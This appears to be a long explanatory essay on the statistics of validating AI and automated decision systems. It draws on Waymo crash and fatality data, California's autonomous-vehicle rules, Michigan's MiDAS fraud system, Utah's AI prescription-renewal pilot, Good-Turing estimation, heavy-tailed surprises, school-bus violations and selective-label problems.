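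Waymo has driven enough miles in Atlanta to answer some questions about its safety but not others. By the end of March 2026, it had driven 5.4 million miles there, with 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, both statistically significant differences. At the human crash rates Waymo publishes for the city, people driving that distance would have about 15 airbag crashes and 35 injury crashes, which is enough to detect a large reduction.

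For serious injuries and deaths, the expected number over the same distance was only 1.2, and there were none. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would go that far without one about 30% of the time. By the end of June the distance had grown to 8.6 million miles, still without such a crash, and that probability had fallen to about 15%. It would take nearly 14 million miles without one to reach 5%.

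### What can be said of deaths

Waymo doesn't report a separate death rate because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

Zipper counted two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles and noted that the company was not directly responsible for either. One happened in San Francisco in January 2025. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light, killing a person in one of them, and that car bumped an empty Waymo. The other appears to be a crash that Understanding AI describes, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was thrown into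 the path of another car.

Waymo's miles per death provide almost no evidence that it is worse than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles for every death. Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo has the worse record by this measure. But at the average driver's rate, 127 million miles would produce 1.6 deaths on average, and two or more about 47% of the time.

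Comparing a single fleet's crash rate with the national rate is also biased against the fleet. The national rate counts each crash once and divides by the miles of all vehicles, while a fleet's rate counts every crash its vehicles are involved in and divides by the fleet's miles alone. Waymo points out that police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average. A fleet of average drivers could therefore have a crash rate almost twice the national one, although the factor may be different for fatal crashes.

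Raifman and Philip Koopman, the co-author of the critique of early release discussed above, think Waymo has driven too little for clear conclusions about deaths. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculated that the company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash before it could claim to match a human rate of one per 100 million. Waymo was then giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, and he estimated that driving that far would take about 20 years. The fleet has since grown, and at 4 million miles a week the same distance takes less than a year and a half. The 300 million figure still holds for a record with no fatal crashes, but Waymo now has two on record, which raises the distance needed for the same claim to about 630 million miles.

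Koopman has since suggested that a clear comparison with human drivers will be possible at around 2 billion miles. Waymo would reach that total in about eight years at its present pace, and sooner if its fleet keeps growing. This assumes that all the miles count towards one record, which Koopman disputes because the software keeps changing.

Until then, the best evidence about deaths comes from more frequent kinds of harm. The 95% fall in serious crashes is encouraging, especially since it is larger than the fall in injury crashes generally. But inferring a similar fall in deaths assumes that serious crashes involving driverless taxis are about as likely to kill someone as those involving other cars. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper he suspects that passengers in driverless taxis are less likely to wear seat belts, which would make a given crash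 more deadly. The serious-injury record therefore makes a high death rate less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### An independent count

The company that reported these reductions benefits from them, although it publishes the underlying data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked an earlier part of the record in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation.

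The main difficulty was that driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even crashes that injure someone. The researchers therefore counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then dropped about a quarter because, for example, a person was driving or the car was not on a public road. They judged the remaining 736, which involved several companies, from the written accounts, and only 22% met the standard.

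Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. In the next table, a relative rate of 1 means that Waymo crashes as often as human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
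| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Hit from behind by another vehicle | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall and injury results are solid. The pedestrian and cyclist results are inconclusive because both intervals include 1. There were no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have been in only about 1.1 over the same distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

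City figures vary for the same reason. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 3% higher in Austin, but the Austin figure is based on two crashes. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been nearly 50% lower than the human rate.

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate an 81% reduction in injury crashes and Waymo estimates 82%, but they use very different human rates, 1.49 and 3.77 injury crashes per million miles respectively. Waymo's rate is higher partly because the company adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busier areas where its cars drive. The similar results are reassuring, but the gap between the human rates shows how important it is to choose that rate well.

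Both injury figures have a more basic bias because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. The overall crash rate is less affected.

High case frequency is only useful if someone can judge the cases as fast as they arrive. The researchers' study covers driving up to the end of 2024 but came out in July 2026, by which time the fleet had driven about 220 million more miles. Judging each incident by hand took time, and they describe the method as unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

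Small counts can also make a fleet look dangerous. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* describes a 2026 report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans, which found that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. Miller objects that the San Francisco crash, in which the speeding Tesla started the chain of collisions, makes up a third of the statistical case, which implies a total of three crashes. With so few, a measured ratio of 1.5 is compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4, even if New York's own figures are exact. They may not be, since the researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data in a note to Gothamist's article.

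### California's mileage rule

Regulators have to decide before a company has driven hundreds of millions of miles. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, a company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to operate commercially. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles summarises the rules in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones. The law firm Covington puts the total before driverless commercial service at 100,000 miles for light vehicles and 1,000,000 for heavy ones.

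If no one dies over such distances, the rule of three still gives only a loose upper limit on the death rate. The last column compares that limit with the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers all vehicles rather than trucks alone.

| Miles without a death | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
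| 100,000 | 3,000 | 2,750 |
| 500,000 | 600 | 550 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 275 |

A fleet a hundred times as deadly as human drivers would have about a 95% chance of completing 50,000 miles without killing anyone. At the human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about 0.1 reported crashes per 50,000-mile phase. A fleet that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 39% chance of finishing the phase without one. The 100 cars that Kalra and Paddock imagined would cover 50,000 miles in 20 hours.

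So the mileage can reveal only gross faults, such as one that makes a car hit something every few thousand miles. The state also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe. Covington reports that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the department will assess its substance, with outside experts if necessary. Before allowing commercial service, the department must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define. Whether an unsafe fleet is approved therefore depends far more on how well officials examine the safety case than on the number of miles.

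To allow for learning after release, the rules also require companies to report collisions, system failures, hard braking and miles driven, and they let the department limit a fleet's size, area, speed or the weather in which it operates. The mileage requirement addresses a complaint from the IIHS researchers, who could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because the other companies did not publish comparable mileage. Hard braking happens far more often than crashes, so it could reveal a problem sooner.

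### When volume multiplies errors

High volume speeds up validation only if people find the errors and stop them in time. Suppose an unemployment agency's software makes 1,000 fraud accusations a week, 10% of them wrong, and the first appeals take six months to decide. By then the software has made 26,000 accusations, including 2,600 against innocent people. Those cases would provide ample evidence about the error rate only if someone had checked them.

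Michigan's unemployment agency had a failure of this kind with MiDAS, a computer system it introduced in 2013. For a time, the system issued fraud findings without employee review. The state later re-examined such findings and reversed most of them, but it had already demanded repayment and penalties from people who had done nothing wrong.

An accusation of fraud is routine for an agency but can ruin the person who receives it, so this task was both high-volume and high-impact. The outcomes were also slow to appear, because the agency depended on accused people to notice the finding and contest it. A low appeal rate is poor evidence that the accusations are right, because someone who doesn't appeal may be guilty or may not have understood the letter.

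Because cases were frequent, a proper trial would have been quick. If staff had checked the accusations before the agency sent them, they would probably have found an error within the first few dozen, even if the system was wrong only 10% of the time. At 1,000 accusations a week, the system would have produced that many in less than a day.

The safe approach is to check cases while volume is low and raise the volume only as verdicts come in. An organisation can cap the number of undecided cases, which is f × D, the number of decisions it makes before it learns the outcome of the first. If the agency could tolerate at most 20 wrongful accusations at a time and feared an error rate of 10%, it could have no more than 200 accusations awaiting a verdict. With a six-month delay, that allows about eight new accusations a week.

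### Longer tasks mean fewer cases

Case frequency can also fall as AI systems become more capable, because people give them longer tasks. An agent that works around the clock and takes one minute per refund completes about 10,000 cases a week. If each task takes 16 hours, it completes about ten a week, and observing 300 error-free cases takes more than six months.

An organisation can run many copies of the agent at once. Thirty of them would finish 300 such tasks in about a week, but someone still has to judge the results. If an expert needs four hours to check each one, 300 checks take 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks for one person. The observation period then depends on how many cases people can check each week, which may be far fewer than the agents can complete.

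Long tasks also contain more decisions. An agent that spends two days rewriting a company's payment software may make hundreds, but they aren't independent cases, because a wrong assumption in the first hour can spoil everything built on it. 300 correct steps within one task are therefore much weaker evidence than 300 correct tasks, although checking intermediate steps can reveal errors earlier and show where they began.

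## How case variety lengthens the wait

Real tasks include different kinds of cases, although the calculations so far treat most of them as alike. Case variety, or how many kinds there are and how unevenly they occur, lengthens the observation window because a system can be reliable on one kind and poor on another. For example, a refund desk may receive many requests about shoes that don't fit or parcels that never arrived, but few about kettles that burned someone. A thousand correct decisions about shoes are weak evidence that the system will handle the kettle requests correctly.

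Staff can list many rare kinds of case in advance and count how often the system has handled each one. Other kinds have never come up, so staff can't list them and can only estimate how common they are as a group.

### The rarest kind that matters

The rule of three applies to each kind separately. If f cases of one kind arrive per day, and those responsible will tolerate an error rate of t on them, that kind takes 3/(t × f) days. The system is ready for the whole task only when it has passed on every kind, so the observation window is the longest of these times:

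T = the largest value of 3/(t × f)

The table applies this to an imaginary refund desk with 5,000 requests a day. When a product has injured someone, the system must pay the refund and alert the shop's safety team. Without the alert, the product stays on sale, so the shop tolerates fewer errors on these requests.

| Kind of request | Arrivals per day | Tolerable error rate | Error-free cases needed | Time |
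|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted or damaged goods | 4,900 | 5% | 60 | 18 minutes |
| Parcel never arrived | 95 | 5% | 60 | 15 hours |
| Product injured someone | 5 | 1% | 300 | 60 days |

There is a 94% chance that none of the desk's first 60 requests mentions an injury. A manager who counted only total requests would end the observation window two months too early.

A rare kind of request lengthens the wait only if errors on it would do a lot of harm. If the desk gets one request a month about an expired $5 voucher, the shop can accept almost any error rate on those requests and needn't wait for 60 of them.

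The shop could let the system pay ordinary refunds after the first day and keep sending injury reports to clerks for the full 60 days. This works only if the shop can reliably tell the two apart. If the AI system does the sorting, an injury report that it fails to recognise is handled as an ordinary refund, and no clerk sees it. To show that the system misses fewer than 1% of injury reports, the shop would again need 300 of them. Handing over one kind of case at a time saves the most time when the shop can separate the kinds by a simple rule, such as whether the customer ticked a box.

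### When evidence about one kind counts for another

Waiting for 300 cases of every rare kind is often impractical, but pooling all kinds in one count can hide a high error rate on a rare one. Suppose the system has handled 3,000 mixed requests without an error. By the rule of three, its overall error rate is below 0.1%. But if injury reports make up only one request in 1,000, a system could mishandle all of them and still have an overall error rate of 0.1%. About three of the 3,000 requests would be injury reports, and three correct decisions can't rule out an error rate of 60% on that kind.

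Pooling cases of different kinds therefore adds information about a rare kind only if the system's errors on all of them have the same causes. This is plausible for some steps of a decision. The system matches a payment card to an order in the same way for shoes and kettles, so 3,000 correct matches are good evidence for both. Judging whether to send a report of a burn to the safety team is a separate skill, and the shop should count only injury reports as evidence of it.

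When different kinds of case share causes of error, a failure in one kind is also evidence about the others. If the system misreads the date on a receipt for shoes, it will probably misread dates on receipts for kettles too. A shop that pools successes across kinds but counts each failure only against its own kind will overestimate the system's reliability.

Partial pooling is a statistical compromise that starts by estimating how much error rates differ between kinds of case. If the system's error rates on 20 common kinds all lie between 1% and 2%, its rate on a rarer kind is probably similar, and a few dozen cases may be enough to check. If the rates range from 0% to 30%, they are a poor guide to the rate on the rare kind. The method still assumes that the rare kind is comparable to the common ones, which people have to judge from how the system works.

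### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is running a trial that depends heavily on pooling. Its Department of Commerce announced in January 2026 that Doctronic's AI system would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

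A patient proves who they are and photographs the label of their current medicine. The system looks up the latest prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, and errors with some can do far more harm than errors with others. The list includes vitamin E as well as apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, which steadies the heartbeat but can cause dangerous rhythms in people with certain heart conditions. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, notes that the state has since removed a drug, which may be why Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*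 gives the number as 191.

The agreement excludes controlled substances, a legal category that includes most opioids. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* also lists injectables, painkillers and drugs for attention deficit disorder as excluded. The exclusion can't cover all painkillers, since ibuprofen and naproxen are on the list. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company left out all injectables for safety and hopes to add some later.

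Exclusions like these shorten the wait by removing kinds of cases where an error could be especially harmful. They are also easy to enforce, because software can compare a drug's name with a list. Complications in the patient are harder to sort, because the system must detect complex cases and conflicting information and pass them to a doctor.

### 250 patients in total, or in each class?

Doctors check every prescription renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

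Press reports disagree about the first number. Axios, citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the same account and adds that the AI becomes autonomous in each class once that class reaches 250.

The agreement uses a single total, "the first 250 patients processed through the system", with no separate count for each class. The legal scholar Michelle Mello reads it the same way, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The office can amend the plan in writing, so a count per class could still replace the total.

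The difference matters less than it seems, because neither number provides much evidence about any one drug. The table assumes that each patient renews one drug, that renewals are spread evenly over the 192 drugs, and that doctors find no errors.

| Reviews | Average per drug | Upper limit on one drug's error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 250 in total (phase one) | 1.3 | 90% |
| 1,250 in total (phases one and two) | 6.5 | 37% |
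| 250 in each of nine classes | 11.7 | 23% |

Counting by class would also treat drugs unequally. The smallest class, drugs that prevent blood clots, has five members, so each would get 50 reviews and an upper limit of about 6%. The largest class, drugs for inflammation and pain, has 50 members, so each would get five reviews and an upper limit of 45%.

To show an error rate below 1% for each drug separately, Utah would need 300 reviews per drug, or 57,600 in total. Even then, if the true error rate were exactly 1% for all 192 drugs, about ten would pass by luck.

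Real prescriptions are spread very unevenly across drugs, so the rarer drugs would get even less attention. If flecainide accounts for one renewal in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that it doesn't appear in the first 250 renewals and a 29% chance that it doesn't appear in the first 1,250. In the last phase, doctors who reviewed a random 5% of renewals would see, on average, one flecainide renewal for every 20,000 renewals processed.

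The plan therefore makes sense only if most errors have causes common to all the drugs. That assumption is reasonable for reading labels and confirming identities, and 250 clean cases would put the error rate on those steps below 1.2%. It is much less reasonable for knowing which patients should stop taking flecainide.

Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. That gives doctors more decisions to review, but decisions about the same patient aren't independent. If the system makes a mistake about a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong.

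A better plan would review each drug in proportion to the harm it could do. Doctors might check only 20 renewals of vitamin E but check every renewal of flecainide for years. A newer Utah pilot comes closer to this. The company August AI will renew about 148 drugs, sorted by risk, starting with the safer ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

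### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare reports that, over the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. According to TechTarget, in the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results to confirm that the drug was still suitable. A second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

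The system sent the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. Reviewers agreed with 69% of those referrals and thought the other 31% too cautious.

At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests, including about 22 that no reviewer supported. It would also send doctors about 87 requests that it could have approved. Those referrals delay patients, but an unsupported renewal might harm them, so a single accuracy figure for all 1,000 requests would hide how often the more serious error occurs.

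Not all 22 would have caused harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, lists no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements reported up to then as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent review.

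The overall rates don't rule out very poor performance on one drug. If a drug accounts for 3% of recommended renewals, the system could be wrong about every one of them and still reach 97% overall. Results for each drug or risk group would show whether the unsupported renewals are concentrated in particular ones. The slides for the board mention clarifying the process for certain drugs, so officials have looked at at least some drugs individually.

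The pilot also shows that evidence from one task can be a poor guide to another. Before launch, Doctronic compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations and reported that the treatment plans matched in 99.2% of them. A state spokesperson told Axios that the system's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. On renewals, the first reviewer agreed with the system only 91% of the time. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of agreement, but treating a sore throat and continuing a heart drug are different kinds of case, so the 500 consultations should have had little influence on how many renewals to check.

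### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a doctor to reconsider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without that review, they wrote, patients may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

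If prescription renewals are nearly all alike, 250 patients are a reasonable start. But thousands of kinds of case are possible if each renewal depends on the patient's particular combination of illnesses and drugs, and most of them will have come up once or never in the pilot. The 192 drugs on the list alone form 18,336 possible pairs, and patients also take other drugs.

The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the company would have to show consistent safety before moving to the next phase. It added that patients must see a doctor at regular intervals, in person or remotely, which limits how long an outdated prescription could continue.

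The state's reply is a good reason not to suspend phase one, in which the doctor who approves a renewal can catch the system's errors. It doesn't address the board's concern about later phases. The agreement lists the measures officials will track, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no score the system must reach. Officials could therefore allow phase two after 250 patients if doctors agreed with the system 91% of the time, or refuse it at 97%.

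Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the partnership, according to Fierce Healthcare. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, said it had set up a joint working group with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), a doctors' association, wrote to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

Utah announced three more health pilots in October, at least one of them with stricter conditions. Nolla Health will prescribe topical acne treatments. Before each reduction in oversight, its system must agree with reviewing doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", meaning patients who must not have the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 97% agreement figure would meet the 95% threshold but its 91% figure would not, so a threshold is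 only useful if it specifies whose agreement counts.

The separate rule for hard stops is a clear improvement, because it keeps thousands of easy cases from masking errors on the dangerous ones. Its reliability still depends on how many hard stops occur. If one patient in 50 should trigger a hard stop, 250 patients would include about five. A system that misses a third of hard stops on average would still have a 13% chance of catching all five.

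### Estimating what nobody has seen

Drug names and hard stops are kinds that people can list in advance. For kinds that have not yet come up, the Good-Turing estimate gives a rough measure of how much is missing. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed it while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. After n cases, it estimates the chance that the next case is of a new kind as

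N₁/n

where N₁ is the number of kinds that have come up exactly once. If staff have seen 10,000 cases, and 40 kinds occurred exactly once, the estimate is 40/10,000, or 0.4%.

Shuffling the 10,000 cases shows why this works. The last case is of a kind not found among the others only if it belongs to one of the 40 kinds that occur once. Each case is equally likely to be last, so the chance of this is 40 in 10,000.

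The same result follows from probabilities. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all cases, the chance that it occurs exactly once in n cases is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Summing over all kinds gives the expected value of N₁. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is the chance that the nth case is of a kind absent from the first n − 1. For large n, this is almost the same as the chance that the next case after all n is of a new kind.

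The estimate is uncertain. With 40 kinds seen once and, say, 20 seen twice, the true chance of a new kind could plausibly be from 0.2% to 0.6%. If no kind has occurred exactly once, the formula gives zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three is then safer, and puts the chance below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Whether having 0.4% of requests be of unfamiliar kinds is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. At a desk that handles 5,000 requests a day, that is about 20 requests daily. If the system gets half of them wrong, they add 0.2 percentage points to its error rate, which a shop that tolerates 5% can ignore. For a bank that tolerates one misdirected transfer in 100,000, the unfamiliar cases alone would produce 200 times as many errors as it allows, even if the system handled every familiar case correctly.

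The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the cases. If Utah's reviewers sorted renewals only by drug class, all nine classes would soon have come up several times, and the estimate would be zero. If they recorded every patient's full combination of drugs and illnesses, almost every case would be unique, and the estimate would be close to 100%. A useful division separates cases that call for different decisions, so for renewals it would take account of failing kidneys but not eye colour.

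The Good-Turing estimate also assumes that future cases come from the same mixture as past ones. That assumption can fail once a system acts alone, because people may start to test its limits. Utah's AI office reported that outside specialists who tried to misuse Doctronic's system had found potential weaknesses. Doctors might never find those weaknesses by observing ordinary patients' cases, however many they observed.

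### Heavy tails

How quickly new kinds of case stop appearing depends on how unevenly the kinds occur. Suppose each kind is half as common as the one before it. The ten most common kinds then make up 99.9% of cases, so a short observation period covers the kinds that account for nearly all cases. Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, and the second is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common as the first, and so on. The 1,000 most common kinds then make up only 62% of cases, with the remaining 38% spread across the other 99,000 kinds.

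The second pattern is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which kinds of case that are each very rare still add up to a large share of the total. Philip Koopman argues that the surprises a driverless car meets may follow such a distribution. If they do, developers can keep fixing the surprises they find and barely reduce how often new ones appear.

Two hypothetical fleets each drive a million miles and meet a surprise once every 1,000 miles. Each fleet then gets a perfect fix for every kind of surprise it has met.

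| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each kind occurs | Once per 100,000 miles | Once per 100 million miles |
| Kinds met in a million miles | All 100 | About 995 |
| Surprises after the fixes | Almost none | One per 1,010 miles |

Fleet B's developers have fixed nearly ten times as many faults as fleet A's, but their cars are about 1% better. To halve the rate of surprises, fleet B would have to drive 69 million miles, with its developers fixing every fault that came up.

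Developers can tell which situation they are in by checking how often the surprises repeat. Both fleets meet about 1,000 surprises in the first million miles. In fleet A, each kind comes up about ten times. In fleet B, about 990 kinds come up exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is that 99% of the next surprises will be new. A long list of fixed faults is therefore poor evidence of safety unless new reports have started to repeat old ones.

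Koopman's argument is strongest if each fix works for only one kind of case. A change that makes a car slow down for any unfamiliar object in its path could handle thousands of kinds at once, including many the car has never encountered. A system can also respond safely to a case it doesn't understand by stopping or asking a person. Sending an unclear prescription to a doctor usually causes little trouble, but stopping a car on a motorway may be dangerous. The heavy tail matters most where the system fails to detect that a case is unusual, or has no safe way to decline it.

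### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles without a human driver in July 2025. On 22 September, one of them came upon a school bus in Atlanta letting children off with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the bus. Drivers must wait in this situation because children may be crossing the road.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after a video of the incident appeared. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely because the fleet was driving so many miles.

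By 20 November, Austin's school district had already counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. At least five happened that month, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software.

In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. The company said it had finished installing the corrected version on 17 November, but the violations continued. Austin had counted more than 20 violations by the time the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026.

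Waymo said in December that nobody had been hurt in these incidents. They would therefore not appear in the crash statistics, however many miles those covered. If a car passes a stopped bus a hundred times without hitting a child, it has made a hundred errors that a count of injuries does not include.

The case gives Koopman's argument mixed support. Stopped school buses are foreseeable, since every learner driver has to know the rule, and developers could have listed them and given them their own observation window. But what looks like one kind of case may contain many, such as a bus seen from a side street, a bus hidden behind a lorry, or a stop arm that is still swinging out. If Waymo's fix handled some of these and missed others, violations would have continued as they did.

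The fix could be checked quickly because violations had been frequent, with nineteen in about 13 weeks, or about one and a half a week. At that rate, two school weeks would bring about three more, so two weeks with none would be evidence, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen below one a year would take three school years without a violation.

### A rare kind of case or a faulty update?

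The 100 million miles are relevant only if the fault was present while the cars drove them. Waymo's recall covers software released on or after 20 August 2025. If the 20 August release introduced the fault, the earlier miles could not have revealed it, and the failure was in how Waymo tested the update.

The timing in Austin fits this explanation, but it fits the return of stopped school buses after the summer holidays just as well. The buses reappeared on the streets at about the same time as the new software, so a count that begins with the school year can't separate the two causes.

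Atlanta's schools date the first violations to May, three months before the August software release. If they are right, that release can't explain all the violations. Violations also continued after the fix, which suggests an older or broader weakness, because removing a single fault from one release should have ended them. But the May violations may have had a different cause, and the fix may have been incomplete.

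The most helpful figure would be the number of stopped buses that the cars met, including those they waited for. If the cars had passed 2 of 200 before the release and 19 of 1,900 after it, the rate would be 1% in both periods, and the release would have made no difference. If they had instead passed 2 of 2,000 before the release, the rate would have risen from 0.1% to 1%, and the release would be the likely cause of most of the violations.

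The best guess from the dates alone is that the cars already had some difficulty with stopped buses and that the August release may have made it worse. If the weakness already existed, the cars need more encounters with stopped buses before they drive alone, and if the update was faulty, they need to repeat those encounters with the new software, regardless of how many the old version had passed.

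## What counts as an observed case

If an AI system has made 1,000 logged refund decisions with no recorded errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its error rate, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the cases are independent and someone would have noticed every error. Many logs meet neither condition, and 1,000 entries may contain only a few dozen useful observations.

### Agreement with a person is not correctness

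Ground truth is the standard by which people judge a decision right or wrong. In shadow mode the handiest standard is whatever the clerk decided, but clerks make mistakes too. If a clerk gets 3% of yes-or-no refund decisions wrong, three systems would score like this:

| System | True error rate | Agreement with the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 97% |
| Wrong on the same cases as the clerk | 3% | 100% |
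| Wrong equally often, on other cases | 3% | 94% |

A shop that judged systems by how often they agree with its clerk would choose one that copies the clerk's mistakes over one that makes none. A system could plausibly copy these mistakes because developers often train such systems on past staff decisions.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. In 22% of the studies, researchers compared the product only with human performance. Doctors disagree with one another, as they did over some of Utah's prescription renewals, so a system's score can depend on which doctors assess it.

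People's choices shape many recorded outcomes, even though these look more objective. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, and they acknowledge that surgery depends on patients' preferences, the surgeon's judgement and changing guidelines. If a family declined an operation that the child needed, a model's correct flag would count as a false alarm.

*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 articles on software that warns when hospital patients are getting worse. It found 21 different combinations of signs used to define getting worse. Three-quarters of the articles included transfer to intensive care as a sign. Hospitals have different rules for admitting patients to intensive care, so the same warning could count as correct in one hospital and as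 a false alarm in another.

Some tasks have a much clearer standard for judging whether the system was right. The model in *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* predicted how long a child would stay in hospital, and the hospital records when each child leaves. Doctors couldn't see the predictions, so the predictions couldn't influence when a child was discharged. Where no such record exists, a shop can have two experienced clerks separately decide a sample of requests without seeing the system's answers, then investigate every request on which the clerks and the system don't all agree. This costs more per case but gives more reliable verdicts.

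### Decisions that hide their own outcome

In the earlier lending example, nobody learns whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. The outcome, or label, exists only when the person deciding chose one way, here to approve the loan.

Suppose a loan officer decides 1,000 loan applications while a system runs in shadow mode. The officer approves 700 and the system would also approve 700, but not all the same ones.

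| Applicants | Officer | System | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | Approves | Approves | 18 |
| 100 | Approves | Refuses | 17 |
| 100 | Refuses | Approves | Unknown |
| 200 | Refuses | Refuses | Unknown |

The officer's loans produced 35 defaults. The system would have avoided 17 of them, but it would also have lent to 100 other people, and the lender doesn't know how many of them would have defaulted. If fewer than 17 would have, the system is better than the officer. If half would have, the system's loans would have produced 68 defaults, nearly twice as many as the officer's. The log of 1,000 decisions is therefore not enough to determine which is better.

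The repayment rate of similar people whom the officer approved can't reliably fill the gap, because they resemble the 100 only in the recorded data. The officer may have refused someone who mentioned in the interview that his employer was closing, and the system had no access to that conversation.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution relies on some officers being more lenient than others. Suppose the lender assigns applicants to officers at random, and the most lenient officer approves 900 out of 1,000. The lender then has outcomes for nearly everyone in that officer's group. It removes the 200 borrowers whom the system rates as riskiest, counts the defaults among the other 700, and compares that number with the defaults among the 700 out of 1,000 whom a stricter officer approved. This works only with random assignment and at least one very lenient officer, and the lender still has no outcomes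 for the 100 people whom even that officer refused.

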